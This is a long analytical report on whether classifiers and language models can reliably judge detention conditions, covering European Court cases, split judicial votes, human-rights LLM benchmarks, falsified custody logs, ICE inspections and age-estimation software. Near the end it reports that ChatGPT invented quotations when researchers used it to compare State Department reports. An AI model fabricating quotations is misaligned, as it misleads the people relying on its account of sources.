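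Two cases about prisoners' right to vote show the effect on labels. John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter in Britain, which barred all convicted prisoners from voting. In 2005 the Grand Chamber held that such a general ban exceeded even a wide margin of appreciation. Franco Scoppola, an Italian convicted of murder, had permanently lost the right to vote. In 2012 the Grand Chamber found no breach in his case, because Italian law applied the ban only to certain offences and to sentences of at least three years.

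If the input describes only the prisoner, the two cases look much alike, yet one is correctly labelled "breach" and the other "no breach". A classifier would need the national law in its input, and preferably an account of how other European states deal with the same question.

The margin of appreciation has little or no place under Article 3. It exists mainly for rights that a state may limit for a good reason, where judges have to decide how far to defer to the state's view of that reason. No reason can justify torture or degrading treatment, so that question does not arise. In *Tyrer*, a petition signed by most of the Isle of Man's voters did not make birching lawful.

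Similar conditions can lead to different findings under Article 3, because treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to violate it. Whether it does depends on how long the treatment lasted, how it affected the person, and sometimes the person's age, sex and health. A cell that is tolerable for a healthy man may be degrading for a man who uses a wheelchair. The difference comes from facts about the two men, which a dataset can record.

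### Four answers for one cell

Space standards look like a disagreement over the same question, but are partly answers to different ones. The cell where Muršić spent the summer of 2010 had about 21 square metres of usable floor. The table shows how many men each body's standard would allow in it:

| Body | Square metres per person in a shared cell | Most men in 21 square metres |
|---|---|---|
| European Court | 3 | 7 |
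| International Committee of the Red Cross | 3.4 | 6 |
| CPT | 4 | 5 |
| United Nations (Mandela Rules) | No figure | – |

When the cell held seven men, Muršić had enough space to meet the European Court's figure but not the CPT's or the Red Cross's. The Grand Chamber declined to make the CPT's 4 square metres the test for Article 3, explaining that the CPT works to prevent ill-treatment and so aims for more protection than the Court enforces. The Red Cross figure, like the CPT's, is a recommendation.

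A developer who merged labels from CPT reports and Court judgments would give a classifier contradictory answers for identical cells. The developer can easily avoid this for numerical standards by storing the area and headcount and comparing them with each standard separately, but "degrading" and "safe and sanitary" have no such measurement.

### How often judges disagree

The votes of the European Court's judges give a rough measure of how many labels are disputed. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collects the votes on 17,604 claims, each a complaint that a state had breached one of ten Convention articles in a particular case. The judges split on about 7% of the claims. In roughly 60% of the split votes by seven-judge Chambers, only one judge disagreed.

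The team trained a neural network on cases up to 2016 and tested it on later ones. Its score on the strict version of F1, which leaves out claims that nobody made, was 0.69 for claims on which the judges were unanimous and 0.54 for those on which they split. Among the split claims, the model did not do noticeably worse on those with closer votes (the correlation was −0.07).

They also checked whether the model's confidence matched the share of judges who found a violation. If four of seven judges find one, the share is 57%, so a model that gives a probability of 95% is off by 38 percentage points. On average, the model was off by 25 points on unanimous claims and 41 on split ones.

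One remedy is to train on the votes themselves, so that a four-to-three case has the label 0.57 instead of 1. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the average gap on split claims fell only from 41.0 to 40.7 points, and the F1 over all claims fell from 0.68 to 0.65. A standard correction that makes a model less confident about everything reduced the gap on split claims to 28 points, but it didn't teach the model which cases divide judges. It increased the gap on unanimous claims to 37 points, and a program that answered "50%" every time would have done about as well on the split claims, given how many had a single dissenter.

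Judges agree on 93% of claims, but a developer who sets aside the other 7% cannot assume that the remaining labels are reliable. The Court sends cases covered by well-established case law to committees of three judges, and these repetitive cases raise the rate of agreement. Judges can also be unanimous about a norm that the parties contest. The vote in *Flores* was three to nil, though the government had disputed the wording for years.

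The other reading is that the split claims matter most, because anyone can apply settled law and judges are needed for the rest. The study partly supports this. In Article 3 cases, judges seemed to divide more evenly when the Court regarded the applicant as vulnerable, as it often does with detainees. However, the published test statistic for this result (1.89) is too small for the reported significance level, so the finding is shaky. Judges also disagreed slightly less in the judgments that the Court lists as its key cases, so the most important cases are not necessarily the divided ones. A likely explanation is that the Court prefers to build its case law on judgments with broad support.

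The two readings suit different uses. A 7% rate of disagreement may be tolerable when sorting thousands of familiar complaints. But the classifier's record on the other 93% is little help to someone whose claim is in the 7%, and its confidence score would probably not show that judges might have disagreed about that claim.

### What language models take the norm to be

A prompted language model needs no labels from the user, but its reading of a norm still comes from its training and from whoever writes the prompt. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable that reading is. The study used 144 invented scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated each into seven other languages. Eleven models generated opinions on the restrictions, and GPT-4.1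 scored these from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, the most extreme case, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation of the scenarios and answers may explain some of these differences. The models also endorsed limits on economic and social rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones, and limits on freedom from torture were among those they endorsed least. Several models gave different answers when asked for a number instead of a paragraph.

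The largest effect came from a one-sentence instruction telling the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without the instruction and nearly 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 was least affected, staying at 2.4. A prison service that writes its own prompt could therefore strongly influence what counts as a breach without changing any training data.

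Some shifts are not errors. The models accepted more restrictions during natural disasters, and a lawyer's answer may also change in an emergency, when states can suspend some rights. But a lawyer's answer should not change because the question is in Hindi. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scenarios asked for an opinion about a policy rather than a finding about a detainee, so newer models given a legal test might answer more consistently.

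### When the annotators disagree

To test whether a model judges violations correctly, researchers need correct labels, and people disagree about these too. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, had language models answer questions from an international survey of values, then had other models decide whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration. Two of the researchers judged 150 answers and agreed on 88%. They disagreed, for instance, on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. An expert on the Declaration settled the disagreements.

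The models matched the final labels 91% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that the models got about 85% of the disputed answers wrong. That would be 15 errors, more than the 13 or 14 that 91% accuracy allows, so Zhou and colleagues may have meant that 85% of the errors fell on disputed answers. Either way, the models did badly on the disputed answers, and the 91% mostly reflects how well they did on the easy ones, where the two people agreed.

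A larger test, *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), left the difficult cases out of its main score. It collected 4,496 answers by four chatbots to questions about the Declaration. Two annotators, who had also written the questions, marked each answer as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned or misaligned. The best language model reproduced these labels with an F1 of 0.90, but that score covers only the answers that the annotators considered clearly aligned or misaligned. Given the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of the 711 partially aligned answers as misaligned, while Fanar, a Qatari model, labelled 91% of them as aligned. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought the models' labels closer together but did not change which models were stricter.

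Even a clear label can rest on a contestable reading of the norm. One question was whether the authorities may detain someone who has made credible public death threats but committed no violence. The annotators marked Grok's and Gemini's answers as misaligned for supporting detention, reasoning that Article 9 of the Declaration forbids detention based on what someone might do. But Article 9 forbids only "arbitrary" arrest and detention. The European Convention expressly allows detention when it is reasonably considered necessary to prevent an offence, and the European Court accepted brief detention of this kind in a 2018 case about Danish football violence. A model trained on this label would classify such detention as a breach even though the Court might well allow it.

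*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes HumRightsBench. The benchmark relies on human-rights practitioners to validate its questions and so far covers only the right to water. Models read a scenario, such as a slum where the standpipes are often dry, and must identify the type of violation, choose the applicable rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. Gemini 3 scored 57.7% overall, GPT-5 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 50.8%.

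Problems with the answer key partly explain these poor scores. Reviewers found that some scenarios could involve more than one type of failure, so the questions now ask which is "most" present, and a model that picks another plausible one gets no credit. The reviewers approved about 73% of the questions on identifying violations and 63% of those on applying rules, and nobody rated three of the nine scenarios. For the remedies, two people scored 40 answers, and their agreement on which ones were good enough was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance. The automatic scoring of remedies was then calibrated against those ratings, so a model's remedy score means very little. Thais and colleagues plan to add the right to due process, which is more closely related to detention.

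### Ways to keep the disagreement

A dataset could store several labels per case, each with its source and date. For *Muršić*, that would preserve the views of the seven dissenting judges. For *Flores*, the dataset's designers would have to decide whether to include the government's "no breach" label. Including it would let any detaining authority turn a clear breach into a disputed one by objecting. It makes more sense to record disagreement among people with authority to decide, such as judges or treaty body members, and to store the parties' arguments separately.

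The classifier could then predict the spread of opinion instead of a single answer. Xu's results suggest that this is hard with the votes available, since only about one claim in fourteen has a split vote to learn from. The spread also has no legal effect, because a four-to-three judgment binds the state as firmly as a unanimous one. A good estimate of the spread would still help in deciding when the classifier should abstain and pass a case to a person.

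Publishing the chosen interpretation takes less work and is more useful. An inspectorate could state, for example, that it labels any night without soap as a breach of the children's settlement, and cite the 2019 judgment. A lawyer could then object that the judgment does not support that reading. Readers can see the problem with the death-threat question only because Raad and colleagues explained their reading of Article 9.

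But publication doesn't give a software company the right to choose. The choice should belong to a body that is legally responsible for it, hears both sides and can correct its mistakes. Such a body can still choose badly, but people will know whom to challenge. It should not be the detaining authority. The Ninth Circuit made much the same point when it refused to let the government decide whether detained children get soap.

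Defenders of classifiers can reply that human judges also have to choose one reading. Gee had to rule either that missing soap was a breach or that it wasn't. Once a higher court has approved a reading, officials are supposed to apply it to every child, and a classifier might do so more consistently than hundreds of border agents. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to a classifier only because it applies a single reading.

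But Gee chose her interpretation after hearing the government's lawyers, who could then appeal. A developer benefits from that process by taking labels from her judgment instead of paying annotators to decide what "sanitary" means. Judges also explain their choice, which helps settle which other cases it covers. The Ninth Circuit treated sleep as essential to safety, for example, so a lawyer can argue that a child who has soap but no mattress is also in unsafe conditions. A classifier trained only on the label "breach" isn't given that reasoning and would need enough similar cases to learn the answer.

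People who agree on the norm can still disagree about whether a particular facility meets it. At a hearing on 1 June 2026, almost seven years after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on soap, Gee complained that the government was still disregarding her orders. "Both sides seem to be operating in different planes of reality," she said, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

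## Is the evidence sound, and do human inspectors do better?

The two sides in *Flores* disagreed about what was happening inside buildings that one of them controlled. A classifier could use only what somebody had recorded there, and the people who keep custody records usually work for the detaining authority. The authority may also withhold what outsiders write. NPR (2023) spent more than three years trying to obtain reports by experts the US government had hired to investigate complaints about immigration detention. NPR had to sue, and a judge found that the government had broken public-records law.

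### *Salman v. Turkey*

In 1992 police in Adana, in southern Turkey, detained Agit Salman, who was apparently in good health. He died in their custody with a broken breastbone, a bruised chest and a swollen, bruised foot. The state's forensic institute attributed his death to a heart attack brought on by existing heart disease and the excitement of his arrest. The government argued that attempts to resuscitate him had broken the bone, and in 1994 a Turkish court acquitted the officers. A classifier reading the Turkish file would have had an autopsy report, an expert opinion and an acquittal, all supporting a finding of "no breach".

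In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for Salman's death and found that his treatment amounted to torture. The Court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. But when only the authorities can know what happened, as in a police cell, an injury or death creates "strong presumptions of fact", and the state must provide a convincing explanation. The Court rejected Turkey's explanation. The autopsy report suggested that cardiac massage could have broken Salman's breastbone, but its author had not checked whether anyone had given it, and nobody had taken proper photographs of the body. In a later judgment, the Court added that the government must produce evidence that casts doubt on the victim's account.

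This reasoning is hard for a trained classifier to learn because it depends on what is missing from a file. A program that adds up the weights of the words in a text gives no weight to an explanation that nobody offered. It might learn that "no plausible explanation" signals a violation, but judges write such phrases after hearing both sides, so a prison's own records will not contain them. A language model can at least be instructed to apply the presumption, but it is doubtful that it would do so reliably, since models struggled with a similar point in the Dutch insolvency cases.

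Writing the presumption in ordinary code would be safer. For each detainee, a program could look for a medical examination on arrival and another on release. If only the second records an injury, the program prints "explanation required", and a person decides whether the authority's explanation is convincing. The program should also print a warning when either examination is missing, because otherwise a prison that examined nobody would have no injuries on record and would pass.

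Counting every gap as a breach would cause false alarms, because clerks sometimes forget forms. Judges also disagree about how far the presumption extends. One partly dissenting opinion at the European Court of Human Rights accepted it for injuries in custody but called it unjustified in a case where national investigations and courts had cleared the police. Turkish courts had also cleared the officers in *Salman*, but the European Court considered the investigation ineffective. Someone would therefore need to judge the investigation before a programmer could decide whether to count its result.

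### False logs and missing ones

On the night of 9 August 2019, two officers at a federal jail in Manhattan were supposed to count the prisoners in a special unit and check their cells every 30 minutes. Staff found one of the prisoners, the financier Jeffrey Epstein, dead the next morning. The officers had signed forms for counts and rounds they had not made. Surveillance video contradicted the forms, and the officers admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that they had falsified them. A classifier given only the forms would have rated the jail fully compliant, and would have given a lower score to a jail whose staff honestly recorded one missed round.

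Other records are missing. Camp East Montana is a tent camp in El Paso, Texas, where US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people it may deport. ICE's own inspectors found 49 deficiencies there in February 2026. Of these, 22 concerned force and restraints, including failures to document and film incidents, according to ABC News' *Inspectors find dozens of safety violations at largest ICE detention center* (2026). ABC Audio (2026) reported that staff had also not documented whether they were making the required suicide-prevention checks.

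In *Immigration Detention* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two deaths at the camp in January 2026. One detainee died by suicide after staff left the person alone for longer than the 15 minutes allowed between checks. Another died of asphyxia while staff were using force, and a coroner ruled the death a homicide. The contractor running the camp did not give ICE the required reports on the use of force and the death, and evidence was missing or destroyed.

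Accurate records can also be misleading. In July 2026 Prisciliano Trejo Ricano, a 29-year-old with acute leukaemia, died after ICE released him from custody in a coma. *Inside ICE's Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that ICE's official tally omits his death because he was no longer a detainee. A month earlier, ICE had ended a policy of reporting deaths that occurred within 30 days of release, according to ABC News' *ICE will stop reporting deaths of newly released detainees* (2026). A classifier that treated recorded deaths as a sign of poor medical care would give a facility a better score if it released patients before they died.

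Software can detect some of these problems by comparing records from different sources. If the log shows a cell check at 3 a.m. but the door sensor and the video show nobody in the corridor, the entry is probably false. A column of entries exactly 30 minutes apart is also suspicious. But comparing records doesn't work if the same people control all of them, or if nobody switches the camera on.

### One incident per category

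Models that score whole countries often rely on the US State Department's annual human-rights reports, including the older ones that Greene and colleagues studied. In August 2025 the department released reports about a third as long as the previous year's. An internal memo had told editors to remove whole categories of abuse that the law did not explicitly require them to cover, according to NPR's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*. In each remaining category, they had to cut the examples to one "illustrative incident", however common the abuse was. The department said it had streamlined the reports to follow the law more closely.

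In *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting*, Zhu and Van Schaack compared the department's new human rights reports with earlier ones and found that much of the evidence about detention was missing. Van Schaack is a former US ambassador whose office used to contribute to the reports. The previous report on El Salvador described overcrowding, shortages of food and water, medical neglect and individual deaths in prisons. The new one left these out and stated that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". The report on Israel shrank from 103 pages to nine and included two sentences on violence against detainees.

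The limit of one incident would make any model that counts incidents unreliable. If one country's old report described 40 cases of torture and another's described one, their new reports would each describe one. The first country would appear to have cut torture by more than 97%, and the two countries would look equally bad.

Counting words about frequency held up well in Greene and colleagues' study, but it could not recover the missing passages about prisons. Zhu and Van Schaack also report that terms such as "systematic" and "widespread" appeared 70–80% less often than a year earlier. If that is a raw count, most of the drop reflects the shorter reports, and a model that measured words per page would be less affected.

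Comparing sources offers some protection. The Political Terror Scale, which grades countries from 1 to 5, scores the State Department's reports separately from those of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, so its users can see when one source suddenly becomes milder than the others. Developers can also treat a sudden gap as a sign that they should stop training on a source. According to Zhu and Van Schaack, under an order of November 2025 the State Department will count diversity programmes, among other things, as human-rights violations. A model retrained on its future reports would learn that definition.

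### Improving the record instead of the prison

If an authority knows how a classifier scores it, it can change its records to get a better verdict. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues analysed this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces its classifier. The Contestant can then change the input from *x* to *x*′, and does so if the better verdict is worth more than the effort or expense of the change. The Jury wins if its verdict on *x*′ is correct for the original *x*.

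Imagine that a classifier flags any prison that logs fewer than 95% of its required cell checks, and that a flagged prison loses $300,000 a year in funding. One prison makes and logs 80% of its checks. With invented costs, it has three choices:

| Choice | Cost of the change | Lost funding | Total | Checks logged | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 80% | 80% |
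| Hire more staff | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Fill in missing entries | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | 95% | 80% |

The penalty is high enough to make hiring worthwhile, but falsifying the log costs a hundredth as much. Raising the pass mark to 99% would only lead to a few more false entries. A risk of detection would deter falsification better. If falsification carried a fine of $1 million, hiring would be cheaper than falsifying once the chance of detection exceeded about 20%. To detect falsification that often, someone would have to compare the log with what happened in the corridor.

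*Strategic Classification* shows that the Jury can sometimes allow for manipulation in advance, for instance by setting a stricter threshold. But when the difficulty of changing the input follows no simple pattern, computing a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, even if the Jury knows the right answer for every case. Computer scientists therefore do not expect anyone to find a fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for the easier aim of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. Both results concern the worst case, and an inspectorate that scored only a few features could probably find a sensible rule. It would still have to estimate how difficult falsification is for the prison, which is hard to learn from records.

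Facilities try to impress human inspectors too. Leqaa Kordia, whom ICE held at the Prairieland detention centre in Texas for a year, told POGO that fresh paint, a new water cooler and pancakes for breakfast appeared around the time of an inspection in December 2025. The company that runs Prairieland denies all the allegations in POGO's investigation.

### Two inspections of the same facilities

The internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ICE belongs to, examined how well human inspectors worked. In 2017 ICE used both a private contractor, the Nakamoto Group, and its own Office of Detention Oversight. The DHS Office of Inspector General, in *ICE’s Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018), compared the two:

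| | Contractor | ICE's oversight office |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities inspected per year | About 100 | About 30 |
| Usual team, over three days | 3–5 people | 6–7 people |
| Standards checked | 39–42 | 15–16 |
| Interviews that the watchdog observed | None in private | About 30, in private |
| Deficiencies found at the same 29 facilities (fiscal year 2016) | 209 | 475 |

ICE's office found roughly six times as many deficiencies per standard checked as the contractor did. Some of that difference may be because the office concentrated on the standards that matter most for health, safety and rights. The watchdog also observed only two inspections by each team and did not choose them at random.

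The watchdog's observations help explain the gap. The contractor's inspectors chose detainees by asking who spoke English, then questioned them briefly, mostly in groups and in front of staff. In one case a guard translated. One inspector recorded, without opening the files, that they contained the required identity documents. At one facility, the watchdog's staff found that nobody could call toll-free numbers until the third day of the inspection. According to the contractor's checklist, however, an inspector had reached the watchdog's hotline from several units on the second day. ICE employees described the contractor's inspections as "very, very, very difficult to fail".

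The two teams disagreed far more than the European Court's judges, who share a case file and split on only about 7% of claims. The inspectors had to collect their own evidence, and much of the difference seems to have come from how they collected it. A classifier that read the contractor's notes would have given consistent answers, but it would have missed anything the contractor had failed to look for.

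More thorough inspections did not ensure that facilities corrected their faults, and a more accurate classifier would not have done so either. ICE's office found 21 repeat deficiencies during its 29 inspections in 2016. Some facilities replied that they would keep their existing practices, and ICE sometimes exempted others from the standard they had failed. According to the Center for Public Integrity, another review by the watchdog found that ICE had imposed only two financial penalties between October 2015 and June 2018, despite documenting thousands of violations.

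### Better grades and fewer visits

POGO and reporters at American University compiled 500 inspection reports by ICE's oversight office, covering 174 facilities. The average number of violations that inspectors reported per inspection fell by nearly 70% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. In fiscal year 2026, up to 23 July, about 74% of the inspections ended in the top rating, "Superior", and no facility failed.

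These ratings would make poor training labels, since only one of the 102 inspections in fiscal year 2025 ended in failure.

The evidence suggests that conditions got worse, though they might have improved. ICE reported 33 deaths in its custody in 2025, the most in over two decades. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the number of people in detention also grew by 75% in the first year of President Trump's second term. ICE also loosened some of its standards. The 2011 version required a state laboratory to test the drinking water every year, and the 2026 version requires neither the annual test nor the state laboratory. A fall in violations can therefore reflect a change in what is labeled a violation.

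Inspections of individual facilities provide stronger evidence. California's justice department inspected the Adelanto detention centre in July 2025 and found inadequate medical staffing and failures to provide timely treatment, even in emergencies. In September, ICE's inspectors found no violations in medical care there and rated the centre "Good". Days later Ismael Ayala-Uribe, a 39-year-old detainee, died from complications of an abscess. According to the coroner's report, he had complained of fever, shivers and bleeding for three weeks. Adelanto could have improved between the two inspections, but his complaints make that hard to believe.

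Kordia said she told the inspectors at Prairieland about dirty water, a lack of halal food and poor medical care. Their report rated the centre "Superior", listed no violations and recorded that all 38 detainees they interviewed were satisfied. This is one person's account, and the company disputes it. If it is accurate, the inspectors had information that the files alone would not have shown, and they left it out of their findings.

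ICE also inspects most facilities less often than it used to, once every year or two instead of twice a year. In late June 2026, 15 of the 45 facilities that held 500 or more people had gone more than 12 months without an inspection, according to CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year*. León (2026), in *Immigration News Today*, adds that five had no inspection on record. GAO found that Camp East Montana opened without the inspection that ICE's policy requires before a new facility takes detainees. In May 2026, DHS closed an independent office that handled detainees' complaints, according to Romero and Pecorin (2026), in *Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down*.

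In November 2026, GAO found in another report, *Immigration Detention*, that ICE was relying more on facilities to inspect themselves and had not used its data on violations to work out how the changes had affected conditions.

ICE's inspectors do record violations, including 22 deficiencies at Delaney Hall, a private detention centre in New Jersey, according to *ICE inspection flags 22 deficiencies at private New Jersey detention center* (Terpstra, 2026). They recorded 49 at Camp East Montana but still gave it a passing grade of "Acceptable/Adequate". ICE does not publish how it converts violations into grades.

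### What people and programs can each find

According to the 2018 review, the oversight office found some deficiencies through private interviews and might have missed them otherwise. Inspectors interviewed every detainee in segregation, used a telephone interpreter and discussed each complaint with officials. A program could show detainees the same questions on a tablet, but someone would have to make sure that no guard was watching and that the prison could not read the answers.

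Unannounced visits make it harder for facilities to prepare a good impression. ICE field staff told the watchdog that facilities could temporarily change their practices because they knew when inspectors were coming. In January 2026 the watchdog arrived without warning at a Florida detention camp known as "Alligator Alcatraz". Its inspectors photographed a small metal enclosure that had reportedly held detainees for up to two hours, according to Human Rights Watch's *Oversight Reports Echo HRW Findings on US Immigration Abuses* (2026). A classifier could have detected the enclosure only if someone had recorded it.

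The authority can limit these advantages by controlling access. Since May 2026, members of Congress have needed advance approval to speak with detainees during visits, according to American Oversight's *ICE puts new restrictions on members of Congress inspecting detention centers* (2026). Detainees may also fear the consequences of speaking.

A program's main advantage is that it can check every facility every day. ICE's experience with monitors stationed at facilities suggests how much inspectors miss between visits. In fiscal year 2017, these monitors noted 6,216 deficiencies at just over 50 facilities, an average of more than 100 each. The year before, the oversight office had found an average of 16 per inspection. Software that only read records would find less than the monitors, who could walk through kitchens and talk to detainees. But it could check every meal log and medical appointment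 at more than 200 facilities, while the contractor's small teams had three days to examine over 650 requirements.

Software could also grade more consistently. If ICE published a formula that converted violations into a rating, a program could apply it identically to a county jail and to a camp for 5,000 people. Human decisions on similar cases can vary widely. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A formula applied consistently can still give wrong ratings, so it would need testing against evidence from visits.

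AI can also help people check large numbers of documents. POGO's team entered the data from its 500 inspection reports by hand, then used AI software to extract the same data and look for discrepancies. Zhu and Van Schaack asked ChatGPT to make comparisons using the State Department's reports, then checked its answers themselves. When they went back to the original reports, they found that it had invented quotations on several occasions.

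## What has happened where algorithms already shape detention decisions?

No court, inspectorate or treaty body is publicly known to let a classifier issue compliance findings against a detaining authority. The closest precedents are tools that assess the detained person, by rating how dangerous someone is, matching a face to a record or estimating an age.

These tools can show how agencies use software, including who decides what it may recommend and how often staff depart from its advice. They are not evidence of how accurately a classifier would judge a prison, because they were trained on different labels. The incentives also differ, since an immigration agency has nothing to fear from its own risk tool, whereas a prison service would want a compliance classifier to be lenient.

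### A risk tool that could not recommend release

In 2013 ICE began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain or release people they had arrested. The law allows ICE to do either with many of these people while their deportation cases go on, but an officer has to consider each person individually. The program rated how likely someone was to abscond and how dangerous they were. It could then recommend release without bond, release on bond or detention without bond, or refer the case to a supervisor.

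ICE later removed two of those options, according to the complaint in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a lawsuit by immigrants detained in New York. Around 2015 the program lost the ability to recommend bond, and in mid-2017 the ability to recommend release. It could still refer a case to a supervisor, but the only substantive recommendation left was detention. David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs, found that the data fitted both changes. He also compared what happened to people before and after June 2017. "Low-risk" here means that the program rated someone low for both flight and danger:

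| New York cases | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All: released without bond | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (2%) |
| All: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low-risk: released without bond | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low-risk: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low-risk: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

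After the change, the program still rated people as low-risk in about 5% of cases, compared with 6% before, but officers now detained nearly all of them. They could ask an immigration judge for release, but they might wait weeks or months in jail for a hearing. The complaint alleged that about 40% of detainees who got a proper hearing were granted bond.

ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. William Joyce, the deputy director of its New York office, said officers still considered each person's circumstances. He said that 2,108 of the 2,477 people they arrested in fiscal year 2019 had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release. ICE's lawyers added that the program increasingly left the decision to supervisors, and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often.

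Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded, because none of this explained why releases had collapsed around 2017, and other evidence showed that ICE was arresting more people without a criminal background. He wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". In March 2020 he ordered the New York office to stop applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The ruling was preliminary, and he found only that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove the policy existed.

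The procedure still looked like an individual assessment. Each detainee had a rating, a recommendation and an officer's decision, so an inspector who opened any one file could have concluded that ICE had followed the rules. The policy became visible only when someone compared thousands of decisions. Testing the risk ratings would not have revealed it either, because the important change was to the recommendations that could follow from a rating. A government could do the same with a compliance classifier. It could leave the model unchanged and still give every prison its own score, but raise the threshold for a "breach" until hardly any prison reached it.

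It is unclear how much the program contributed to the fall in releases. Officers had detained more than half of the low-risk group even when the program could still recommend release, and they remained free to overrule it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, an academic study of the released records, accuses officers of manipulating the tool to justify blanket detention. On that account, people had chosen the policy and would probably have carried it out without the software.

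Hellerstein's order addressed the office's policies and practices and did not mention the program. In December 2020 the plaintiffs returned to court with a motion, published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). They said that ICE was still using the program as modified in 2017, and that ICE's own witness could not name any substantive policy the agency had changed to comply. This is one side's account, but if it is right, winning the case did not restore the missing recommendation.

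### Estimating an asylum seeker's age

Custody rules depend on a detainee's age. States must hold juveniles apart from adults, so placing a 16-year-old in a cell with adult strangers can be a breach even if the same cell would be lawful for a 19-year-old. If officials have recorded the boy's age as 19, a compliance classifier that reads the file will find no breach.

The UK interior ministry, the Home Office, plans to use software to estimate the ages of asylum seekers from photographs of their faces. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the technology could be in full use during 2026. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide published in May, puts the start in 2027 instead and describes 2026 as a year of testing.

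Immigration officers already judge age by eye when someone has no documents and gives an age the officers doubt. They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. Otherwise they treat the person as a child and send them to a local authority for a fuller assessment. Under the plan, officers would also see an age estimate from a program trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The Home Office argues that this would be much quicker than X-rays or scans, need no medical procedure, and let officers test their own judgement.

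Age estimates are least precise for people around 16 to 18, where precision matters most. The Home Office, citing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that even the best systems are wrong by about two and a half years on average in this age group. It also accepts that accuracy varies with ethnicity, skin tone, sex, place of birth and photograph quality, but its guide gives no figures by group for its own tests.

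Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained some of those figures from a leaked Home Office report of April 2025. The ministry had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The best-performing supplier's algorithm tended to overestimate minors' ages, and on average it estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It was less accurate for female faces. For men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was twice that for other groups. For girls under 18 from the same region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough to classify a 14-year-old as an adult if the algorithm overestimates her age. According to Home Office data, Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group among people whose age officials questioned in 2025.

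The leaked report did not make clear whether that algorithm came from Cognitec, the German company whose system the Home Office has since bought through a contractor, so Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for Cognitec. The system classified more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults from webcam photographs taken at border crossings, and more than a third from better photographs taken at an immigration office. Across all the sets of photographs, it classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but fewer than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds. The border photographs are probably closer to what officers would have, since the leaked report described photographs from first encounters with asylum seekers as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

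The Home Office could reduce these errors by raising the threshold, so that the program classifies someone as an adult only if its estimate is well above 18. Shops that use such software often set the threshold at 25. But Lighthouse Reports found that a higher threshold widened the relative gap between groups. With the threshold at 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be misclassified. With the threshold at 24, the West African was more than ten times as likely to be misclassified.

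That ratio can mislead because it can rise even when fewer children in both groups are misclassified. Suppose, hypothetically, that a higher threshold cuts the error rate from 50% to 10% for one group and from 24% to 1% for the other. The first group's error rate goes from about twice the second's to ten times as high, but 40 fewer of every 100 children in the first group are misclassified. The higher threshold is clearly better for children, though the error rates are still unequal. It would also lead officials to treat more adults as children, and the Home Office has a duty to protect the children who would live with those adults.

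When asked about error rates by ethnicity, sex and country of origin, the Home Office said in a written answer to the UK Parliament (2026) that its tests had shown "promising performance and accuracy", but it gave no rates. It also said it had not yet decided how officers would see the results or how much weight to give them. It told Lighthouse Reports that it would treat people as children in cases of uncertainty, and that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials independently. Cognitec replied that all algorithms tested by NIST show such biases, and that its own biases are low compared with those of similarly accurate systems.

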